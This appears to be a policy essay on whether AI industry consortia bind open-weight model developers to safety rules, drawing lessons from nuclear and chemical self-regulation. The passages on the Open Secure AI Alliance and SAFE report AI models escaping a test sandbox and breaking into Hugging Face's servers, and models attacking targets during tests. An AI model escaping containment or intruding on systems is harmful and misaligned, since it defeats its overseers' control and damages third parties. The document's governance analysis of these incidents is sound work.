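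A hypothetical example shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities $500 million in shutdowns, new rules and shared liability. If inspections cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, they are worth $5 million a year to each utility. An equal share of INPO's current $110 million budget would be about $4.2 million, so each utility gains by paying to inspect its rivals. If an accident hurt only the plant's owner and neighbours, the other 25 utilities would gain nothing from inspecting that plant.

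The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw the same motive in the oil industry, whose reputation also depended on its worst performers. It considered INPO as a model but saw obstacles to copying it. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that one was size, since only 26 utilities ran all of America's nuclear sites. The commission also thought that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying compromised its work on safety standards, according to Petroleum News. INPO does no lobbying, partly to protect its credibility. The oil industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the Petroleum Institute in 2011.

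Developers of open-weight models are less exposed to one another's failures than reactor operators are. Everyone knows which reactor has failed, but investigators may be unable to trace a model that someone has altered and renamed. Even if they can, the victims bear most of the harm. The developer's rivals have no shared insurance bill to pay, and no regulator can suspend their licences, because publishing weights doesn't require a licence. Sellers of closed models might even gain customers.

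If legislators reacted to a disaster by restricting all open weights, developers that depend on open releases would have good reason to worry about the least careful among them, much as chemical companies worried after Bhopal. That worry doesn't guarantee a strict programme, because it led chemical companies to create Responsible Care, which was not strict. And companies that release only closed models would not have the same worry, so a consortium of both kinds would differ from INPO, whose members all shared it.

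Inspectors also have less time with open-weight models. INPO returns to a nuclear plant for decades, and the NRC can shut the plant down if its safety gets worse. Peer pressure on an open-weight developer has to work before the developer uploads the model.

Members of an AI consortium could create some of the missing exposure by contract. They might agree to pay into a common fund whenever any member's open model contributed to serious harm, which would give each member a reason to read the others' test reports before release. The fund's administrators would still have to establish whose model the attacker had used.

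## What have AI alliances asked of open-model developers?

The chemical industry's programme was weak, but it gave members more than 100 practices to carry out and a yearly self-assessment for the chief executive to sign. AI alliances have mostly asked for less. Since 2023, the AI Alliance, Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, have published safety guides, research and tests, but hardly any of these require a member to do anything before it releases a model's weights.

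### The AI Alliance's guide, tools and survey

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Hugging Face, Intel, NASA, MLCommons and Partnership on AI. In its launch announcement, the alliance promised safety benchmarks, a catalogue of vetted safety tools, and material to inform policymakers. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Weiss (2023) described the group as an apparent attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and reported that the founders had not yet decided how it would govern itself.

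The AI Alliance's *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* introduces newcomers to the US government's framework for managing AI risk, Meta's safety research, Mozilla's advice on trustworthy AI and MLCommons' safety benchmark. It also gives some recommendations for building safe applications. The editors ask readers to help expand it.

The evaluation projects in the AI Alliance's *AI Safety, Governance, and Education* are more practical. One gathers popular testing tools into easy-to-install packages. Another, DoomArena, simulates attacks on AI agents to find gaps in their defences. These tools could save a lot of work for a company building a customer-service assistant on someone else's model, but they are less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because most of them test the finished application.

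At the end of 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues, who work at Meta, IBM and other members, surveyed the Alliance and received 110 responses. On average, respondents rated safety about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications, and they put legal and regulatory reasons ahead of customer satisfaction. Two-thirds had not come across a use that was too risky to deploy. Respondents distrusted existing benchmarks, and their top request was better safety tests. About half worked at enterprises, many of which only use models, so the survey is a poor guide to what model developers think. But Spisak and colleagues, writing for the Alliance's own safety group, acknowledged that safety had been "less of a focus" as companies kept releasing open language models.

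### What members have to do

The AI Alliance's charity is free to join. In *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*, the Alliance asks applicants to share its values, commit resources such as staff or computing, make its membership more diverse and increase its influence. Applicants show that they share its values through open-source contributions, open innovation and open standards, and they don't need a safety record.

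According to the AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*, members should take part in at least one area of work or project after joining. The areas include hardware and advocacy as well as safe and trusted AI, so a chip company could meet this expectation without doing any safety work. Neither the entry criteria nor the expected contributions include testing a model before release.

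The AI Alliance does have one set of rules with penalties, its *Code of Conduct*. People can report harassment, insults or the publication of private information to community stewards, who investigate. Penalties rise from a written warning to a permanent ban. These rules meet most of the tests for a binding norm, but they apply only in the Alliance's own spaces and to people officially representing it. They wouldn't apply if a member company uploaded a dangerous model without testing it.

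The contrast is less damning than it looks, because the Alliance adapted its code from a template that many open-source projects use, and requiring politeness doesn't cost members any sales. A release norm would be much harder to write and would cost some members a lot more.

### What the association's dues pay for

In June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two organizations, a charity for research and education and a trade association for technology and advocacy. Companies that join the association automatically become members of the charity. In January 2026, the association's annual dues ranged from $1,250 for a small company to $75,000 for an "anchor" member, a tier open by invitation only.

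By July 2026, the association had new membership tiers. Platinum members got a seat on its policy steering committee, Gold members could vote for the committee, and Silver and start-up members got neither. Companies that pay more get more influence, as at the Linux Foundation's AI bodies, but here that influence is over a committee that deals with public policy.

The AI Alliance's association plans to spend its dues in 2026 and 2027 on a publicity campaign, written explainers, education for Congress and federal agencies, and a policy framework modelled on one from the early internet. The plans include no money for testing models. The association is open about the purpose, warning that regulation "could significantly block open source AI models" and describing the other side as "well-organized and well-funded".

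Members who engage in this kind of advocacy may sincerely believe that restrictions on open weights would do more harm than good, and legislators need to hear from the people a law would affect, so the advocacy isn't evidence of bad faith. But the safety work could give the advocacy undeserved credibility, because both bodies use the AI Alliance name and share a marketing team. A legislator who hears about the safety guide and the testing tools could easily assume that members have to use them. If the association encouraged that assumption, it would be using the tools for misleading promotion, however good they were.

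The Alliance could set a binding rule for models released under its name without having to persuade its 200 member organisations. Its Project Tapestry brings together model developers, data providers and owners of computing infrastructure to work on open AI. If Tapestry produces a model, the Alliance could require that the model be tested with its refusals removed before anyone publishes the weights.

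### Meta's smaller role

Meta's Llama models made it the company most identified with open weights. In 2025, it supplied a founding co-chair for the boards of both the AI Alliance's charity and its trade association. By August 2026, the Alliance's *Leadership* listed no Meta representative on either board. Yann LeCun sits on the charity's board, but he has left Meta and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. The only director listed for the trade association was IBM's Anthony Annunziata, who also chairs the charity. The Alliance still named Meta as a member in July.

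Meta's products have changed too. Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (aicentral, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*). It announced a stronger one, Muse Wonder, in October, but had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Nobody has shown that this change explains the missing board members. But if Meta keeps its best models closed, a strict rule on open weights, or a disaster involving them, would harm less of its business. The Alliance can't assume that Meta, its co-founder, will keep the interests it had in 2023.

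### Partnership on AI's advice on open release

Partnership on AI has given developers more specific advice. In October 2023, it published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) for public comment. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used as the basis for many applications. The recommendations depend on how capable a model is and how its developer plans to release it. *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) explains that they cover everything from narrow, specialised models to frontier models, and from fully closed to fully open release.

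The blogger Tim Boucher tried the online version, selecting a frontier model with open access. The resulting guidance recommended that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they were confident in their risk management, and only then consider open release. Boucher summed this up as "don't do that", which overstates the advice, since it allows open release later. Z.ai took a similar approach in 2026 when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

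A developer that published a frontier model's weights on the first day would plainly be ignoring the advice. But the advice doesn't specify how long the restricted stage should last or what would justify ending it, so a developer that waited two weeks and one that waited two years could both say they had followed it. Waiting also costs money, and nobody checks whether developers do it or penalizes those that don't.

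In 2024, the Partnership on AI turned the guidance into checklists. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) names three, for frontier models with restricted release, frontier models that stay closed, and general-purpose models with open release. None covers frontier models with open weights. The gap may be deliberate, because a checklist might seem to approve a kind of release that the Partnership had advised against, at least at first. The gap has since become more awkward. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to aicentral. A developer of an open-weight frontier model could choose the open-release checklist simply by calling its model "general purpose".

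The Partnership also extended its advice to other companies. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* says that comments on the 2023 draft had persuaded the organization that responsibility for open models goes beyond the original developer. In July 2024, it published work on reducing risks along the "value chain", the series of companies that adapt, host and build on an open model. Including these companies makes sense because the original developer can't control downloaded copies, but it also lets each company blame the others. A binding version would have to specify each company's duties, and hosts and application builders would have to agree to them.

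Critics have long doubted whether the Partnership changes what its corporate members do. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying that civil-society groups had a shrinking role and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes. Access Now also favoured an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because several of its members made the technology. In its later guidance for open models, the Partnership asked companies to accept delays that some of them would dislike, which partly answers Access Now's complaint about its influence. To answer it fully, the Partnership would need to show that a member had delayed a release because of the guidance.

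### The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions

The Frontier Model Forum sets the most demanding entry conditions of the four bodies. Its *Membership*, as of September 2024, requires companies to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Companies must show that they review safety throughout a model's life and that the review "may lead to the delay or suspension" of deployment. They must also support outside evaluations and fund the Forum for at least three years.

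These conditions offer some protection against adverse selection, because a company with a poor safety record can't simply pay to join. But they test only whether a company has a review process, as did the audits that failed to reduce chemical companies' pollution. A developer whose reviewers approve every model could still qualify if those reviewers had the power to object. The published conditions also include no later inspections and no penalties for members whose standards fall.

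The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to carry out inspections on its present budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $3 million in 2025, compared with about $110 million for the nuclear industry's inspectors. The Forum's board has one representative from each member company, most of them policy staff, and no outsiders.

At least four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have published open-weight models: Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. An open model four months behind the leaders should easily do that, so several Chinese developers might qualify on capability, but so far all the members are American.

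Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum's director still counted it as a member in June 2026. Late in 2026, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quoted staff from the other five members but nobody from Meta, though this omission doesn't show that Meta has left.

### An agreement to share warnings

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety or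 security. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

The agreement makes sharing legally safer but doesn't require it. Its full text is private, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces the limits on use.

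Sharing warnings about jailbreaks is more useful for closed models, because a company that has already published a model's weights can use such a warning only for its next release. Warnings about dangerous abilities could help open-model developers more, because a member might learn from a rival's tests to check its own model for the same ability before publishing the weights.

### Little guidance on open weights

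By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. None has open weights in its title, although some of their methods apply to any model. In its technical report on protective measures, part of *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Forum notes that companies releasing open weights "may have different practices" from those that keep models on their servers.

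According to the report, developers rely more on protections after deployment, such as monitoring users, than on removing dangerous knowledge from the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives up many of the protections that Forum members depend on most.

The Forum has been more direct about other companies' open models. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director warned Congress about "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs without permission. The new model can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, and once its weights are public, criminals can use it freely. The danger is real, but the warning also serves the interests of the Forum's members, whose products the distillers copy. Fixing the problem would not require any member to change how it publishes its own weights.

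The Forum has also paid for some useful tests. Its founding members and philanthropists backed a $12 million research fund, which supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Safety teams outside the Forum can use it, including those at companies that publish open weights. Like OpenSSL, the test is a shared resource that costs its backers money but doesn't limit their products.

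### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons comes closest to giving models a public mark. MLCommons' *Get Involved* describes it as a member-funded consortium with more than 125 members. In December 2024, the consortium released AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models judge whether the answers are safe. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train a model to pass.

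A model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe. The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference built from existing open models. If the reference answered 2% of prompts unsafely, the grades would work out like this:

| Grade | Compared with the reference | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 1% |
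| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 6% |

MLCommons grades models against a definite standard as an outside examiner, which is more than the other bodies offer. But a poor grade has no formal consequence. In the first set of results, the only model rated "Poor" was a version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which went on publishing new versions. MLCommons pointed out that OLMo was a research model that its makers had not designed with safety in mind. A low public grade may still embarrass a company that sells to cautious customers, and a government or insurer could require a minimum grade.

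AILuminate also tests the model as its developer ships it, which helps a business choose a chatbot but reveals much less about how open weights could be misused. MLCommons could add a second grade for the model with its refusals removed, but that test would need harder questions because the danger would then depend on what the model can do.

### The four tests applied

| Body or document | Content | Cost to members | Who checks | What follows a breach |
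|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance charity | Take part in at least one area or project; no release duty | Staff time or other resources | No check stated | No penalty stated |
| AI Alliance association | Pay dues; no release duty | $1,250 to $75,000 a year in January 2026 | The association can see who has paid | No safety penalty stated |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Restricted access before open release of frontier models, for an unspecified time | Delay, for developers that follow it | Nobody | Nothing |
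| Frontier Model Forum membership | Published risk guidelines and a review that could delay a model | Staff, support for outside evaluations, three years of fees | The Forum, at admission | No later penalty published |
| Frontier Model Forum sharing agreement | Limits on how members use shared information; sharing is voluntary | Staff and legal work | Not public | Not public |
| AILuminate | Graded test of unsafe answers | Small for a large developer | MLCommons | A low public grade |

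### Does guidance have to come first?

Defenders of these bodies argue that it is too early for binding rules. A rule needs a test that people trust, and the AI Alliance's members said in 2024 that they didn't trust the tests they had. Tests also go out of date quickly. Meserole told Congress that many public hacking benchmarks were nearly useless for comparing new models, because so many models now score close to the maximum. If a consortium had written one of those benchmarks into a rule in 2024, members might now be running a test they learn little from. These defenders see shared tests and voluntary guidance as the groundwork for rules, and think a body that skipped them would end up with bad rules that are hard to change.

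This is a good argument against fixing a danger threshold now, but a much weaker one against procedural requirements, such as testing a model with its refusals removed. A consortium can update the list of tests each year without changing the rule. The Forum's members have also shown they can negotiate a legal agreement when they want one. They spent about a year working out how to share threat information without breaking competition law.

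### From guidance to requirements

Little of this guidance has become compulsory for open-weight developers. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Partnership on AI offered its guidance to the European Union as a model in 2024, but the offer didn't oblige developers to follow it.

The Forum's subject, frontier AI risk, has moved further toward formal standards. Meserole's testimony cites a draft American standard, INCITS 594, for managing the distinctive risks of frontier AI. INCITS writes information-technology standards under ANSI's rules, so the largest developers shouldn't be able to dominate the vote as they could on a foundation's board. Compliance would still be voluntary unless a customer, insurer or law required it. A standard that requires only a documented process would also have the same weakness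 as the chemical industry's audits.

California provided a more direct route in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A consortium's advice can therefore affect what a company has to explain in public, even if the company never agreed to follow it. But the industry has so far written down little consensus on open weights for such a law to draw on.

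## What does the Open Secure AI Alliance commit its members to?

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance's supporters cite the break-in as their main evidence that defenders need open weights.

### The break-in and the letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

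Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what the intruders had done. Closed AI tools blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. So the staff ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

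Companies that favour open weights were already worried about new restrictions. On 24 July, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others published an open letter asking policymakers to encourage advanced open models. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the signatories accepted that open weights carry real risks but wanted a stronger open ecosystem instead of a ban. Red Hat, which also signed, calls the letter Microsoft's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote the letter and mentions it in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

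Nvidia launched the alliance the following Monday, 27 July. The Stack connects the launch to Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones.

### Who joined

Reports differ on how many founders there were. SiliconANGLE says roughly two dozen, while Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* says more than 40. The best figure is probably 37, the number of partners the Linux Foundation named on launch day.

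Nvidia has since added newcomers to its launch announcement, which now names 122 "inaugural partners". The newcomers include Amazon and Visa, which joined by 4 August, and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reported Canonical's arrival in September.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Meta is not on it either, although it signed the letter, and the list also does not include Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face had used.

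Most members are security firms, software companies or businesses that use AI, such as Uber and DoorDash. Only a minority, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, publish well-known open-weight models. A rule about releasing models would therefore place little burden on most members. They might welcome it, since they have to trust the models they download, though some would dislike waiting longer for free models.

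### What the launch announcement offers and asks for

Members mostly offer software. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and audit. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a file format for storing model weights that prevents a downloaded file from running hidden code. Hugging Face had already offered Safetensors to a separate body, the PyTorch Foundation, so not all of the contributions are new work for the alliance.

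More tools followed a week later, including some that could help developers test models before release. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes Garak, which scans a model for data leaks and jailbreaks, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates simulated attacks. Another member, Cognition, released an evaluation of security and alignment risks in models built on open-source ones. These tools are useful, but sharing them is a much smaller sacrifice for the companies than limiting their own releases would be.

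In the same launch announcement, Nvidia listed SpaceXAI's plan to publish the weights of its Grok models as a contribution. It didn't mention any test that the models would have to pass first.

In the announcement, Nvidia also asked governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones. It wants companies and governments to pay for shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators. The Linux Foundation added that policymakers should not confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. The Frontier Model Forum's director had stressed to Congress the danger of misappropriation, and each group's emphasis suits its own members.

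The announcement doesn't require members to do anything. Nvidia wrote that openness should come with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rapid repairs, but didn't say who had to provide them. A member could release a new model without testing it and not break any alliance rule.

### A new home, but no published rulebook

The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a press release on 14 September. The foundation calls itself a neutral home where competitors can work together.

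The day after the move, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own a host that could refuse to distribute untested models, and the Linux Foundation will have no say in how Nvidia uses that power. Goodtech's view that giving up the alliance removes any suspicion that Nvidia wants to dominate the field therefore seems too generous. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips.

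Neutral governance also leaves open who gets a vote. If the alliance is governed like other Linux Foundation bodies, the few companies that pay the most could block a release rule that most members wanted.

In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had an enrolment link but no charter, list of directors, voting rules or admission conditions. It invited new members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators". The alliance had apparently still not published a charter by early December. The Linux Foundation (2026) led its November newsletter with other AI projects and left the alliance out of its main announcements, but this is only weak evidence that little had happened.

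### Why defenders want models they can run themselves

Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for having capable open models. A security team that depends on a closed model can lose access to it during an attack because of a refusal or an outage. The team may also have to send an outside company its logs, which can contain passwords and customers' data. The Linux Foundation argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models to understand and simulate attacks. Red Hat points out that in Hugging Face's case, the attack came from closed models and the defenders relied on an open one.

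This is one incident, and the companies that publicise it have a stake in open models. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less, though those teams would still depend on the developer. We also can't judge from this incident how much open models help attackers.

More importantly, it is an argument against banning open weights, and a safety norm doesn't have to ban them. If Z.ai had been required to test GLM 5.2 with its refusals removed, the model would have come out somewhat later, but Hugging Face could still have used it unless the results had been bad enough to stop the release.

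The alliance's members also argue that security depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions, logs and guardrails. They are right when a company is trying to control its own agents. But a criminal who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards, so the model still needs to be tested on its own.

### The missing developers

The day after the launch, Muncaster (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that some prominent companies had not joined. The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matters for incident reporting, because OpenAI's models carried out the best-known attack. Anthropic's absence matters less for a rule on releasing weights, since it sells access to closed models. OpenAI and Google have both published open weights, so their absence would be a more serious gap. All three are planning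 a standards body of their own.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had stayed out of the alliance because of concerns that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, The Stack reports. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models, open or closed. That would be far stricter than anything the alliance has proposed, and it might also slow down competitors that offer their models for free.

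Nvidia also has a clear interest in open models. The alliance says on its website that open models extend competition to "chips, applications, and services", and Nvidia sells chips. Companies that download a model need hardware to run it, so Nvidia can profit from a popular open model no matter who made it.

The safety work is still real. Members have published working code, and Nvidia was open about wanting to influence policy. But the alliance has no rule about releases, so it would become promotional cover if its members told legislators that it already keeps open releases safe.

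### How SAFE would work

The closest the alliance has come to a rule is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance published SAFE on 4 August as a request for comments, a draft that anyone can criticise or try to amend. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice on preventing them. According to THE Journal, members could include model developers, companies that use AI, cloud and hosting providers, independent researchers and government bodies. The same process would apply to open and closed systems.

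Members would have to report only certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). In aviation, a near miss is an event that could easily have caused an accident but didn't. An AI example might be an agent that escapes its sandbox but that engineers stop before it reaches anyone else's computers. How much members must report will depend heavily on which near misses the final text covers.

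The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if it had believed the environment was simulated. Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem four days earlier. Its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe the deadlines. The last column applies them to a member that discovers an incident on Monday 2 November 2026, assuming they run from the time of discovery.

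| What the member does | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | At once |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | Thursday 5 November |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | Friday 6 November |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 2 December |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 31 January 2027 |

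Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, logs, the tools an agent used, its permissions, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Reviewers would check whether a cloud or testing supplier had undermined a safeguard the member relied on.

The public report can be held back for security, legal or investigative reasons, which is a large exception. A company facing a lawsuit could probably delay it for a long time.

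### The aviation model

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme that NASA runs for American aviation. The aviation scheme has received more than a million reports. TinyFish, an AI company, argues that SAFE lacks what makes that scheme work. NASA holds the data and removes people's identities, and the law protects people who file reports from enforcement action.

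A company that reported to SAFE would have no such immunity, so an honest account of its mistakes might help a regulator or a plaintiff. The alliance can't fix this alone, because only legislators can grant immunity. Another difference is that the aviation scheme takes reports from individual pilots and air traffic controllers, whereas SAFE would depend mainly on organisations, whose lawyers may advise them to say as little as possible.

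The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. That would be better than a board made up of large funders, but SAFE's neutrality depends on who appoints its governors and pays its analysts. Nvidia and Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, may soon become one company.

SAFE was still a draft in early September, and there is no public sign that the alliance had adopted it by early December. Cybersecurity Dive questioned from the start how much support it would get, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not members.

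### Would SAFE bind anyone?

If the alliance adopted the draft unchanged, SAFE would mostly pass the test for definite content. Two people with the same facts could usually agree on whether a report arrived within four business days, but they might disagree about which near misses count or when a public report is "appropriate".

SAFE would also pass the test of cost, because preserving evidence and writing reports takes staff time, and admitting a failure can lose customers. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, so SAFE would add less cost for them in the most serious cases, but few companies now have to tell anyone about a near miss.

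Checking is much weaker, because SAFE can analyse only the reports it receives. Victims could report some of the incidents that companies don't. For example, Hugging Face could have reported July's attack even if OpenAI had kept quiet. But if an agent escapes inside a company's network and does no damage outside it, nobody else is likely to find out.

SAFE fails the test for consequences. The Linux Foundation describes it as a way to learn from incidents, without blame or enforcement, and mentions no penalty for a member that doesn't report. Members therefore have an incentive to hide their failures, since publishing them would hurt their reputations. To counter this, the alliance could require each member's chief executive to sign a yearly statement that the company has reported everything it should, and expel members that sign falsely.

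Even with penalties, SAFE would do little to control the release of open weights. It mostly applies after something has gone wrong, when the weights have already been released, and criminals won't report themselves. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to use the draft's suggested safeguards, such as blocking an agent's internet access by default.

Reports could still help a developer that hasn't published its model yet. If one member learned that another's agent had escaped its sandbox, it could test its own model for the same behaviour before uploading the weights. The alliance could require this testing without developing much that is new, because it has the tools and one member, Thinking Machines, already tests its models with their refusals removed.

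## Do AI developers keep the promises they sign?

The Open Secure AI Alliance has no rule about releases, so nobody can test whether its members follow one. But AI companies have signed other safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked whether some of those companies kept them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

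In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

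The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because they list Palantir among the companies with no points but give it full marks in their detailed table. Counting Palantir as zero produces the 17%. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking or the overall average, which rounds to 53% either way.

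The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can identify them. Much of that average came from companies that don't make models that generate such content and got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

### What public evidence can miss

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and still scored badly. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

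Some of what AI developers do becomes known only when someone asks them. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Z.ai, but the company had a written policy of notifying regulators if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI, the top scorer in the White House study, had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

Public evidence can also overstate how well a company keeps its promises. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up, even if they had shared nothing there. Some commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for almost any constructive step. The scores also can't show whether signing changed what a company did, since it may have done the same things before it signed.

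Weight security is especially hard to compare between closed and open-weight developers. A closed developer has to prevent theft for as long as the model could do harm, whereas an open-weight developer publishes the weights on release day. Meta scored zero on weight security, but this mattered less for a Llama model it was about to publish than it would have for a closed one.

Open-weight developers still need good security before release. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have protected nobody if a thief had taken the weights on the first day. If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer has to guard it indefinitely, though it may never have needed strong security before. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role. An open-weight developer could promise to secure every model until it decides to publish it, and to keep securing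 any model it withholds.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state when a risk would become intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The promise to publish a framework was easier to check than most of the White House commitments because it required a specific document by a set date.

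Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by August 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework in August 2025.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged in February 2025 that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Since Meta had published a framework, the group was evidently judging what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed.

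Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) were by then ten months late. At least four of those six publish open-weight models, but so do several companies that published a framework, including Google and Meta.

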